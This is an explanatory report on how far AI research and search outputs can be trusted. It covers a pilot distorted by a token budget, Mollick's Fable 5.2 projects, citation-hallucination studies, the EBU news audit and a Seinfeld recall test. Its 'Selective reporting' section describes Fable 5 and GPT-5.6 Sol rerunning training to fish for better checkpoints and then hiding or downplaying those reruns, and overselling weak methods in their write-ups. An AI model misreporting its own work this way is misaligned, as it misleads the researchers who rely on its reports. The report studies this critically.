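A low token budget can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose one model usually needs 3,000 tokens to solve a problem, another needs 9,000, and the budget is 8,000. The second model will often return nothing, even if it would solve more problems when allowed to finish. The weaker model would then score higher, although every score was calculated correctly.

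Token limits are sometimes worth studying, since someone who pays for every token may want to know how often a model finishes within 8,000. But the conclusion has to include the limit and say that the models did not finish within 8,000 tokens in 22% of runs. Saying that they could not solve 22% of the problems would be a claim about their ability, which the experiment did not test.

Repeating the blank runs with a larger budget would show which explanation is right. If most of them then return answers, the budget was the problem. Checking the log could also help without new runs, because a run that the software cut off ends exactly at the limit. A pilot is meant to reveal such faults before the main study, so GPT-6 Astra should have changed its setup when 22% of the answers were blank.

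Checking the report against the log would not reveal the mistake, because the 22% appears in both. The reviewer has to ask why the runs failed. Kosmos made a similar error when it read too much into small differences in membrane fats. Its evaluators accepted only 57.9% of its synthesis statements.

### Selective reporting of real results

The write-ups from another Epoch test, InnovationEval, were misleading for a different reason. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new post-training method. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's achieved 35% of the published method's gains on a generous assessment, and 15% after an adjustment for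 slower training and for gains that Epoch judged out of scope.

The models' own write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, and random variation made some of the runs look better than others. If a method's scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 2, the best of ten runs will average about 63. That 63 is a real measurement, but readers can learn very little about the method from it unless they know about the other nine runs. Fable 5 mentioned its repeated runs only in passing and only for some measures, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its repeated runs at all.

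Both write-ups also described at length methods that had little effect, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work behind those methods. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

These models had at least some of the information they needed to write a fairer account. Both wrote in their transcripts that the repeated runs would falsely raise their scores, and Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model during training). Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's pilot could have been a misreading of the data, whereas these write-ups omitted facts that the models had already recorded. Checking the individual numbers may not reveal the problem in either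 kind of report.

### Mollick's projects for Fable 5.2

Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, used Fable 5.2 before its public launch. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he asks whether the model counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He answers "almost", because the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

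He calls this uneven ability "jagged AGI", a term he was already using in April 2025. He described the models of that time as superhuman in some areas but unreliable enough that people often needed expertise to know where they worked (quoted in Willison, 2025). In November 2026, he wrote that the jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which made it harder to describe.

Fable 5.2 did well on several tasks where success was easy to check. Mollick asked it to turn a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, something he knew of no public instructions for doing. Fable studied the code of the keyboard's two companion apps to work out how to control the lights and detect movements of the knob and joystick, then wrote six playable games on its first try. Mollick would probably have noticed a wrong guess about the hardware as soon as he tried to play.

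Mollick also asked Fable to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales representatives about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to prepare the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan, but he wasn't sure it would make money. Fable estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success.

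He stopped the project at the demonstration stage, partly because he worried it would take customers' money without giving them something of equal quality. Fable seemed to assume the infrastructure for running the service, which did not yet exist, would be easy to build. Even if all the agendas were real and the summaries accurate, that would not show whether anyone would pay for them.

In another test, Fable had to find an unsolved empirical problem in entrepreneurship and do original academic research on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls the outcome "actually interesting and useful", but this is a passing remark rather than a review of the study's methods. An interesting finding can still depend on a flaw in the data, as GPT-6 Astra's pilot shows.

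### The rebuilt Auden course

In his most demanding test of synthesis, Mollick asked Fable to recreate a course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. "Fate and the Individual in European Literature" had 6,000 pages of reading, and students had to memorise long poems and translate others. Much of the information about it is scattered among students' notes and Auden's letters. Mollick wanted the recreation to be fun and to teach people about poetry.

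The resulting website has a piece on each of the 35 major works on Auden's list. It also covers what he wrote on the blackboard, the records he played and the work he assigned. Fable went through Auden's published scholarship and added his comments on the poems from other sources. It then ran separate agents, some to criticise every word and others to check the claims against the sources. Mollick checked the site himself and with other advanced AI models, and found no major errors. He thinks the project would have taken people months.

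This is a strong result for a large synthesis of scattered material, and far better than the one Ho got from his article in early 2026. It does not give an error rate, because there is no count of the claims Mollick checked. If someone checks 100 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean about 60 mistakes on a site with 2,000 factual claims. The other AI models may also share some of Fable's gaps, and an entrepreneurship professor may miss errors that a scholar of Auden would notice.

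The faults Mollick did find were mostly of taste and judgment. The first version, a fifteen-week course website with tests, was accurate but dull. When he asked for something beautiful, Fable made a children's game about ringing bells. He had to give more feedback before he got something he liked.

The model made a different mistake when he asked it to explain why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered. It wrote confident readings without considering what Auden had said about the poems. This was a serious omission in a reconstruction of Auden's course, especially since the model had already gathered so much of his criticism.

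Fact-checking agents could easily miss this. Suppose, to invent an example, that the site says a short line makes the reader pause over a death, but Auden had written that he meant the line to be comic. An agent can check that the quotation is exact and that the line is short. But the interpretation makes no claim about Auden, so the agent would find no conflict with a source unless it also checked what he thought. A visitor could still reasonably assume that a site about Auden's course reflects his view.

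The basis of the claim is therefore unclear, as it was with the bakery owner's supposed preference for predictable costs. The interpretation may be good, but the visitor needs to know that it comes from the model, not from Auden. Where his comments survive, the site should also give them and explain any disagreement.

The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but had found none of them on its own. Mollick is unsure how much to blame the model, because his instructions may have been unclear. That doubt is fair for the bell-ringing game, since people disagree about what makes a website beautiful. It is a weaker excuse for leaving Auden out of the readings, because the site's purpose made Auden's views relevant.

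### How far each set of tests supports Mollick's view

Mollick's projects show that Fable 5.2 can produce long, complicated work in which a careful user finds no major factual errors, but not how often it does so. He chose and ran the projects himself and, for the Auden site, gave the model several rounds of feedback and relied on its fact-checking agents. A user who asks a quick question gets much less checking. Tests with many factual questions are a better measure of whether hallucinations have become rare, and the newest models still get some of those questions wrong.

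Epoch's test is better evidence about reliability, because it gave six models the same tasks and graded them against a standard that its own employees have to meet. The models were weakest at designing experiments and interpreting results, which supports the part of Mollick's view that concerns judgment. The results are weaker evidence on whether simple errors have disappeared, because the 65% average combines accuracy with qualities such as design and usefulness, and we can't derive a rate of false statements from it. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are also a small sample of office work, and some of Epoch's preferences in charts and articles are particular to Epoch.

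The two accounts differ in tone partly because the tests had different rules. Under Epoch's rule of one attempt with no help, Mollick would have had to judge the dull first version of the Auden site. With feedback like his, GPT-6 Astra might have corrected its pilot after a single comment about the token budget, but someone would have had to notice the problem first. Mollick could see that his website was boring by looking at it, whereas a reader of the pilot's results would have to check the experiment's settings to learn that 22% of the runs had run out of tokens.

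## Citations in deep research reports: links that never existed and sources that do not support the claim

Deep research reports usually have links beside their claims so that readers can check them without repeating the research, but some of those links do not work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) draws on more than 200,000 links collected from AI answers. In ten systems it compares closely, 3% to 13% of the links had probably never existed. More often, the link works and the page covers the right subject but does not contain the claim.

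### Telling an invented link from a dead one

A web address is a string of tokens, so a model can predict one like any other text. Suppose an agent has read several pages on a city's website, all with addresses that end in a topic and a year. To cite a 2025 cycling survey, it can write an address in the same pattern, which will look right whether or not the page exists. Rao and colleagues suspect that agents blend the addresses of retrieved pages in roughly this way, but they could not inspect the commercial systems to confirm it.

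A link that fails to open may also be a real page that someone has since removed. The researchers therefore checked links in two steps. First, a program requested each page. An error code, a failed connection or a timeout meant that the link did not resolve. They made an exception for the code that websites use to turn away automated visitors, because nearly all of those pages open in a browser. The program then looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of past copies of web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, the page had once existed and the link was stale. If it had none, the researchers counted the link as hallucinated:

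invented links = links that do not resolve − stale links

The archive is incomplete, so a real page that vanished before anyone archived it would count as invented. This error makes the rates too high, so it is safer to treat them as estimates than as lower bounds, which is what Rao and colleagues call them.

Most of the links (168,021) came from three models answering expert-written questions in 32 fields. The 3–13% range comes from a different set of 100 research questions. The links listed for the ten systems on that set total 23,269.

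| System | Links per question | Did not resolve | Probably invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 113 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 41 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 24 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 6 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
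| GPT-4o mini with search | 4 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 4 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |

A stale link probably came from a real search, because the page used to exist. About two-thirds of the broken links from OpenAI's deep research agent were stale. The four GPT models at the bottom of the table had no stale links, so every broken link they gave was probably invented, as one would expect if the addresses came from the models' weights instead of from search results.

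These systems date from 2024 and 2025. On the expert questions, the newer GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better on broken links in general. 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links and 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's did not resolve, compared with 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share also varied by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

### Whether more citations mean more errors

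Rao and colleagues conclude that citing more sources does not make each citation more reliable and may make it less so. The first part is well supported, but the second depends heavily on one system, Gemini's deep research agent, which gave the most links and invented the highest share of them. Among the other nine systems, the pattern is closer to the reverse. The four that gave three or four links per question invented 5.4% to 8.8% of them, while OpenAI's agent gave 41 per question and invented 3.5%.

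In the paper's comparison, deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, and models that do a single search invented 4.8%. Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, so it largely determines their overall rate. How a system connects its citations to the pages it has read probably matters more than how many citations it gives.

At these rates, an average report from Gemini's agent had about 15 invented links, while an average report from OpenAI's had one or two. A reader who clicked five random links in the average Gemini report would have about a 49% chance of finding no invented ones.

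### Repairing broken links

Broken links are the easiest citation error to fix because a program can test a link without understanding the claim next to it. Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, a short tool that sorts links into live, dead, probably hallucinated and unknown. They gave it to three models answering 435 of the expert questions, so the models could check their links and replace bad ones before finishing. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

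The tool helps only if the model acts on its results. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still bad. The tool also could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated requests. When the researchers tried 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

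Link checking can also hide invented findings. If a model invents both a finding and the link to its source, the tool will reject the link, and the model may replace it with a link to a working page on the same subject. The citation then looks better, but the finding is still invented. The experiment measured whether the links opened, not whether the replacement pages supported the claims. Rao and colleagues also suggest allowing an agent to cite only pages it has visited. This would prevent invented links, but the agent could still misreport those pages.

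### Three tests for one citation

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checks whether each citation's link opens, whether the page is about the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supports the claim's specific facts. The third check, which measures citation support, is the hardest to pass.

In an example from HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, a citation passes the first two tests and fails the third. A user asks for a straightforward benchmark for hallucinations. The assistant recommends SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and cites the 2024 paper that introduced it. The assistant says the questions are challenging and cover diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge.

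The paper exists and the assistant has its details right, so a link to it would open. It is also relevant, since it is about SimpleQA. But the paper requires that "reference answers should not change over time", which rules out time-sensitive questions. Someone who wanted to test whether a model knows this week's news would choose the wrong benchmark if they relied on the assistant's description.

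The rest of the sentence is fine, which makes the error harder to notice. A checker that looks for general agreement between the sentence and the paper could easily accept the error. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, is stricter and counts a source that supports only one component of a claim as partial support.

CompareDR's checker also gives separate verdicts on whether the cited page supports a claim and whether the available evidence as a whole does. The two verdicts can differ. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes an agent that wrote that a billion-dollar AI investment by the accounting firm PwC was roughly 0.5% of annual fee income. That percentage was not on the cited page. The agent got it from a LinkedIn post and a PwC article that it had in its input but did not cite. The figure may well be right, but readers cannot confirm it from the cited page.

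### Working links with weak support

Onweller and colleagues at PwC ran their three tests on 14 models that answered research questions using web search. A program extracted each claim and its link, then fetched the linked page. A language model then judged whether the page was relevant to the claim and supported it. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
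|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% supported the claim they were cited for. Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5 on support, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2.

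The support scores are best read as how often a reader who opened the link would find the claim confirmed. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain, so the scores do not mean that up to 61% of the claims were false. The scoring also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage applied to all the uncited sentences before it. Writers often cite this way, but a model may have meant the link to cover only the last sentence, so this rule may have caused some of the failures.

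The study also varied the maximum number of tool calls, which are actions such as running a search or opening a page. GPT-5.4's support score was 79% with two calls, 46% with ten and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80% to 58% over the same range. The shares of links that opened and pages that were relevant both stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, in which a model with more passages in its input is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page.

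That explanation is plausible, but the experiment covers only two models. An agent with two calls also has little to cite, so the high scores there probably rest on few citations. But the decline continued beyond ten calls for both models, so those small samples are unlikely to explain all of it.

### Finding the source that does support a statement

When a citation fails, another page in the same report may support the statement. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, measured this by building two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The first grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the second marks which sources actually support it. Comparing the grids gives two scores:

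citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations

citation thoroughness = citations whose source supports the statement / all supporting pairs of statement and source

In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so citation accuracy is 57%. There are ten pairs of a statement and a source that supports it, and the answer cites four of them, so thoroughness is 40%. Two of the three inaccurate citations are attached to a statement that none of the sources supports. The third is attached to a statement that a different source on the list supports, so changing the link would fix it.

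Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested nine public systems on 303 questions and reported results as of August 2025. Among the deep research agents, GPT-5's had the highest citation accuracy at 79.1%, followed by those of You.com (72.3%), Microsoft Copilot (62.1%) and Perplexity (58.0%). Gemini's had the lowest, which the paper gives as 50.3% in its results table and 40.3% in its text. GPT-5's accuracy with ordinary web search was only 31.4%, so a longer research process does not always make citations less accurate.

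The audit also measured the share of relevant statements that none of an answer's listed sources supported. This was 12.5% for GPT-5's agent and 97.5% for Perplexity's, but the second figure is hard to reconcile with the other results. An average Perplexity report had about 30 statements, about seven of them relevant, and six citations, three or four of them accurate. If 97.5% of the relevant statements were unsupported, a report would usually have no supported relevant statements, and nearly all the accurate citations would have to be on statements the audit had classed as irrelevant.

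The support grid is also uncertain, because a language model filled it in. In a check of 100 judgments, the model's answers correlated only moderately with human labels (0.62). The audit is more useful for showing that systems often cite the wrong source than for ranking the systems precisely.

### HalluHard with and without web search

The two studies of citation support mostly look at single reports, but people often ask follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used 950 difficult questions about law, research, medicine and coding, with a second language model playing the user and asking two follow-ups each time. Except in coding, the models had to cite sources, and the judging system read the full text of those sources where it could, including PDFs. A claim counted as hallucinated if its reference was wrong or the source did not support it.

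| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

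The coding figures instead measure the share of whole answers that used a nonexistent package, function or similar item. Search greatly improved the research and medical results, but GPT-5.2's legal results and Claude's coding results were slightly worse with it. Both models date from late 2025. HalluHard's leaderboard page still lists them, with search, as the strongest configurations. It gives both a hallucination rate of about 30%, which understates the rate for GPT-5.2.

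On the research questions, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Unsupported content was more persistent, falling from 83.9% to 29.5% of claims for Claude but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because paper titles appear all over the web, while detailed findings often appear only in the papers themselves. Many papers are PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. A model could therefore find the right paper, read a summary of it and fill in the rest from its weights. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which probably explains part of the difference. An encyclopedia page is easier to report accurately than a paper the model cannot open, though the paper may be the better source.

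### Checking claims one at a time

Unsupported claims need a different fix from broken links because the checker has to read the source. OpenScholar, for example, does a final check of its own draft. HalluHard's judging system is more independent. It splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence, fetches full texts, selects the most relevant 1,500 words or so, and gives separate verdicts on the reference and the content.

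To test the automated judge, two postgraduate students labelled just over 120 claims by hand, which took about ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. They agreed on 92.5% of the content verdicts. The judge agreed with their joint verdicts 87.9% of the time, so it was useful but missed some errors.

Suppose a report has 100 cited claims, 30 of them unsupported, and a checker is right 88% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims. It would catch about 26 of the 30 and wrongly flag about eight supported ones. A person would then need to check around 35 claims instead of 100, but about four unsupported claims would get through.

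Checking every claim with a leading model can be expensive, and *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) provides a test for cheaper checkers. The test uses a long report on 25 subjects, from Amtrak to Antarctic penguins, with 624 pairs of claims and citations. Most of the claims are sound, but the rest have planted faults: false facts, working links to irrelevant pages, and plausible pages that do not support the claim. The last kind is especially useful for testing a checker because it would pass both a link test and a relevance test.

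The right correction depends on why a claim failed. The PwC percentage needs a link to the page it came from. The SimpleQA sentence should omit "time-sensitive". If no source supports any part of a claim, the agent should remove it or say that it found no evidence. Telling an agent to add a citation to every sentence could make the report worse, since the agent might attach a relevant page to a claim it should have removed.

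### How an early error reaches the final report

Some errors begin long before the agent writes its report. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, traced these errors through the agents' visible logs using the DeepHalluBench benchmark. They divided each log into cycles of planning, searching and summarising, then checked the planned steps and claims in every cycle.

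Suppose a homeowner asks an agent about grants for insulating a house built in 2005. The agent reads about one scheme and wrongly notes that all grants are for houses built before 1990. From then on, it searches only for other kinds of help. In its final report, it suggests considering a loan and describes three real loans, each with an accurate citation. A checker could approve every citation without discovering that the owner qualified for a grant.

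DeepHalluBench has 100 questions, chosen or altered to be difficult, so its error rates are higher than ordinary use would produce. Across six agents, 10% to 15% of claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved, and another 7% to 21% cited the wrong documents. In the five agents whose planning was visible, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps built on an earlier hallucination, even on these questions. In the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors came in the first third of the log.

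A more frequent planning error was to ignore part of the request. The agents ignored between 4% and 28% of the separate requirements in the questions. For example, an agent asked to find full-time jobs might ignore "full-time" and return part-time ones. Every link could work and every job description could be accurate, but the report would not answer the user's question. Catching this error requires comparing the plan with the request, preferably before the agent starts searching.

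The agents also made less use of pages they found later in a search, even when those pages were more relevant. Zhan and colleagues call this an anchor effect and recommend correcting errors early, before later steps build on them. In the insulation example, checking the grant page again after the first summary would have been enough to catch the error.

A single misleading document might still change an agent's conclusion, especially if the agent finds it just before writing and has no time for another search that might contradict it. This would not necessarily conflict with the anchor effect, which concerns how much of the retrieved material an agent uses overall.

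Checking links and claims would not solve this problem, because a misleading page can open, be relevant and contain the cited claim. The agent needs to compare the page with independent sources, especially if the agent has just reversed its conclusion because of that page.

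## Questions about the news: the European broadcasters' audit and the problem of outdated knowledge

An outdated page can mislead the reader even if it supports a claim word for word. News questions are especially prone to this, because the right answer can change overnight while a model's weights still encode the old one. In 2025, journalists working with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, and the BBC graded 2,709 answers from four AI assistants and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. About two-thirds of those answers had a problem with sources, and outdated information was among the most common factual mistakes.

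The assistants have changed since then, but the figures are still in use. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cited them in July, along with a survey in which 10% of people used chatbots for news, up from about 7% a year earlier. When the audit came out, the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Two smaller tests from 2026 cover later models. In one, assistants denied a real event, and in the other, a model wrongly corrected its user.

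### How the journalists graded the answers

For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", came from real audience searches and were not chosen for difficulty. All four assistants could search the web, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks for the test.

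The 271 journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer. They graded answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated opinion from fact, and whether they added editorial comment. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
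|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 14% |

The accuracy column is derived from the audit's published counts and excludes misquotations. Including misquotations, 20% of all answers had a significant accuracy problem. The columns overlap because one answer can have several faults.

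The 45% is therefore not the share of answers that were wrong. Gemini gave flawed answers far more often than the other assistants but made the fewest significant factual errors. Its problem was that 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page, and 54% credited a source incorrectly or in a way that could not be checked, such as "according to RTVE" next to a link to another outlet. In some of the other sourcing failures, the link worked but the page did not contain the claim, which is also common in research reports.

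The wording of the questions may have made Gemini look worse. Every question began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini complied only by mentioning the broadcaster's name. Few ordinary users make that request. About 34% of the other three assistants' answers had a significant issue, which is probably a fairer summary of the audit than 45%.

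The graders also worked for organisations with a stake in the result, since news publishers are in dispute with AI companies over the use of their articles. Hiding the assistants' names prevents favouritism between companies, but journalists could still have been strict with all of them. Each broadcaster's project team reduced that risk by checking that the significant issues its graders reported had clear evidence. But nobody graded human-written answers by the same rules, so the audit does not show how much better a journalist would have done.

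In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later, even though the first round had mostly used paid versions. The share with a significant accuracy issue fell less, from 31% to 25%. The broadcasters had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so fewer were about fast-moving stories, which may explain part of the improvement.

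### Outdated facts

The grading form had no separate category for outdated information, so its share of the 20% is unknown, but there are clear examples. Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was still pope, although Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. ChatGPT also named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor after he had left office. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked who had won the country's legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 result, although a more recent election had been held a month before the question.

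The assistants did worst on questions about changing stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one account. For a death toll, this can put a count from the first day beside one from the third week without showing that the later count replaced the earlier one.

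The assistants refused to answer just 17 of the 3,113 questions, which included extra ones about local news. Most of these questions had an easily available answer, so the assistants needed to look it up and report how recent it was, rather than refuse more often.

### The denial of Maduro's capture

In early January 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Donald Trump announced it, and officials in both countries confirmed it, according to Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026). Within hours, the magazine Wired asked several AI assistants about the event.

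CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and stated that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. The version Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, more than a year before the raid. Perplexity said that no credible reporting supported the question's premise, that Maduro was still president as of late 2025, and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

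Wired called this expected behaviour for models with a knowledge cutoff. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, disagreed. On 5 January, two days after the raid, it asked ChatGPT the same question. This time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the answer depended on whether ChatGPT decided to search.

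The two explanations are compatible, since the cutoff explains why the model's recall was out of date and the missing search explains why it relied on recall. The Tow Center repeated the test only once, when there was much more coverage to find, so its result is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT fails in this way. But it does show that the cutoff alone did not prevent a correct answer. Perplexity gave another reason for its own failure, saying that its system had flagged Wired's question as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it.

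Even without a search, the denial was bad reasoning. Training text that ends in September 2024 contains no report of a raid in January 2026, whether or not the raid took place. The absence of a report is therefore no evidence either way:

P(raid | no report in the training text) = P(raid)

A model may reasonably start by giving such a raid a low probability, because foreign armies seldom capture presidents. But a user's question about a specific raid is some evidence that it happened, and the model has none against it. Without a search, the model should have answered that its information stops in September 2024 and that it could not confirm the report.

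Perplexity made a similar mistake in the EBU's audit. Georgia's public broadcaster, GPB, asked it whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about this on the broadcaster's site, 1tv.ge, and wrote that, according to 1tv.ge, Musk had not.

### Five steps to a current answer

An assistant has to complete several steps to answer a question about a recent event, and the examples show failures at each one.

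1. **Recognise that the answer may have changed.** "Who is the Pope?" contains no word such as "latest", and the same name had been right since March 2013. A question about yesterday's election result gives a much clearer signal.
2. **Decide to search.** ChatGPT's search tool is on by default, but this only makes it available. CJR explains that searching costs time and computing power, so an automated system decides which questions need it. The companies do not disclose how these systems work.
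3. **Find a current page.** Asked about bird flu in 2025, Copilot told the BBC that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. It cited a BBC article from 2006.
4. **Use the page instead of outdated recall.** In May 2025, Gemini described Trump's re-election to Radio France as a possibility. The White House page it cited had the correct information.
5. **Date the claim.** Several assistants repeated an early US estimate that the Myanmar earthquake might have killed 10,000 to 100,000 people. They left out that it was a forecast from the first hours or days, to which the US Geological Survey's model had given a 35% probability.

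Small failure rates at each step add up. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an assistant completes each step 95% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that it completes all five is

0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.77

so it would fail somewhere on almost one question in four. Some of those failures would do no harm, because an old page and a new one often agree. On a question whose answer has just changed, most of them would produce a wrong or misleading answer.

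It is often hard to tell from an answer which step failed. In its reply to Yle about the Pope, ChatGPT cited a Yle page and the Wikipedia article about Yle, which has nothing to do with the papacy. ChatGPT may have searched and found nothing useful, found an old page, or ignored a good one. The developer could check this in the system's logs, which users cannot see.

### When recall and a retrieved page disagree

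A model can have the right page in its input and still answer from what it learned in training. Years of training text called Francis the current pope, so a retrieved page has to overcome a strong learned tendency to name him. Copilot's contradictory answer about him, given to the Dutch broadcaster NOS, may show the influence of both the training text and a retrieved page.

The audit cannot prove that this happened, because the claim that Francis was still pope could have come from an old version of a page. Gemini's answer about Trump is better evidence, because the page it cited was correct but the answer still described the situation before the election.

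A model trained always to rely on the retrieved page would still give outdated answers when the page is old. Copilot based its bird flu answer on a source that was almost 20 years old, although the model could probably have recalled more current information from its training. To choose well between the page and its training, an assistant needs the page's date, its own knowledge cutoff and today's date.

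Suppose that in December 2026 a user asks a model with a cutoff of January 2026 who runs a ministry. The model recalls Ms Adams, but a search returns a page from 2024 naming Mr Brown and one from September 2026 naming Ms Clarke. Only the September page should override the model's recall. The best answer is that Ms Clarke held the post as of September, since she could have left in October. If the search tool strips the dates from the pages, the model has no good way to choose between Brown and Clarke.

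A user's message can also conflict with what a model recalls. The question about Maduro contained correct information that was newer than anything in ChatGPT's weights, and ChatGPT rejected it. But a model should not simply believe its users, because they also make mistakes. A small experiment from July 2026 tested how well models weigh their recall against what users tell them.

### Correcting a user who was right

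In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, the blogger shubhamg began the experiment by asking Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 about a 1995 episode of *Seinfeld*. In the episode, Jerry takes a lie detector test because he will not admit to watching the soap opera *Melrose Place*, and his friend George only gives him advice. The blogger's message was hurried and full of typing errors, but it correctly named Jerry. The model replied that George took the test, and it invented a girlfriend for him.

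To measure how often this happened, shubhamg sent the same message 30 times with search switched off, then repeated the test on Opus 5 the day after its release. Other versions of the test added the Claude app's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's message. In the last row below, the user asks directly who took the test and makes no claim.

| What the model received | Opus 4.8 wrong | Opus 5 wrong |
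|---|---|---|
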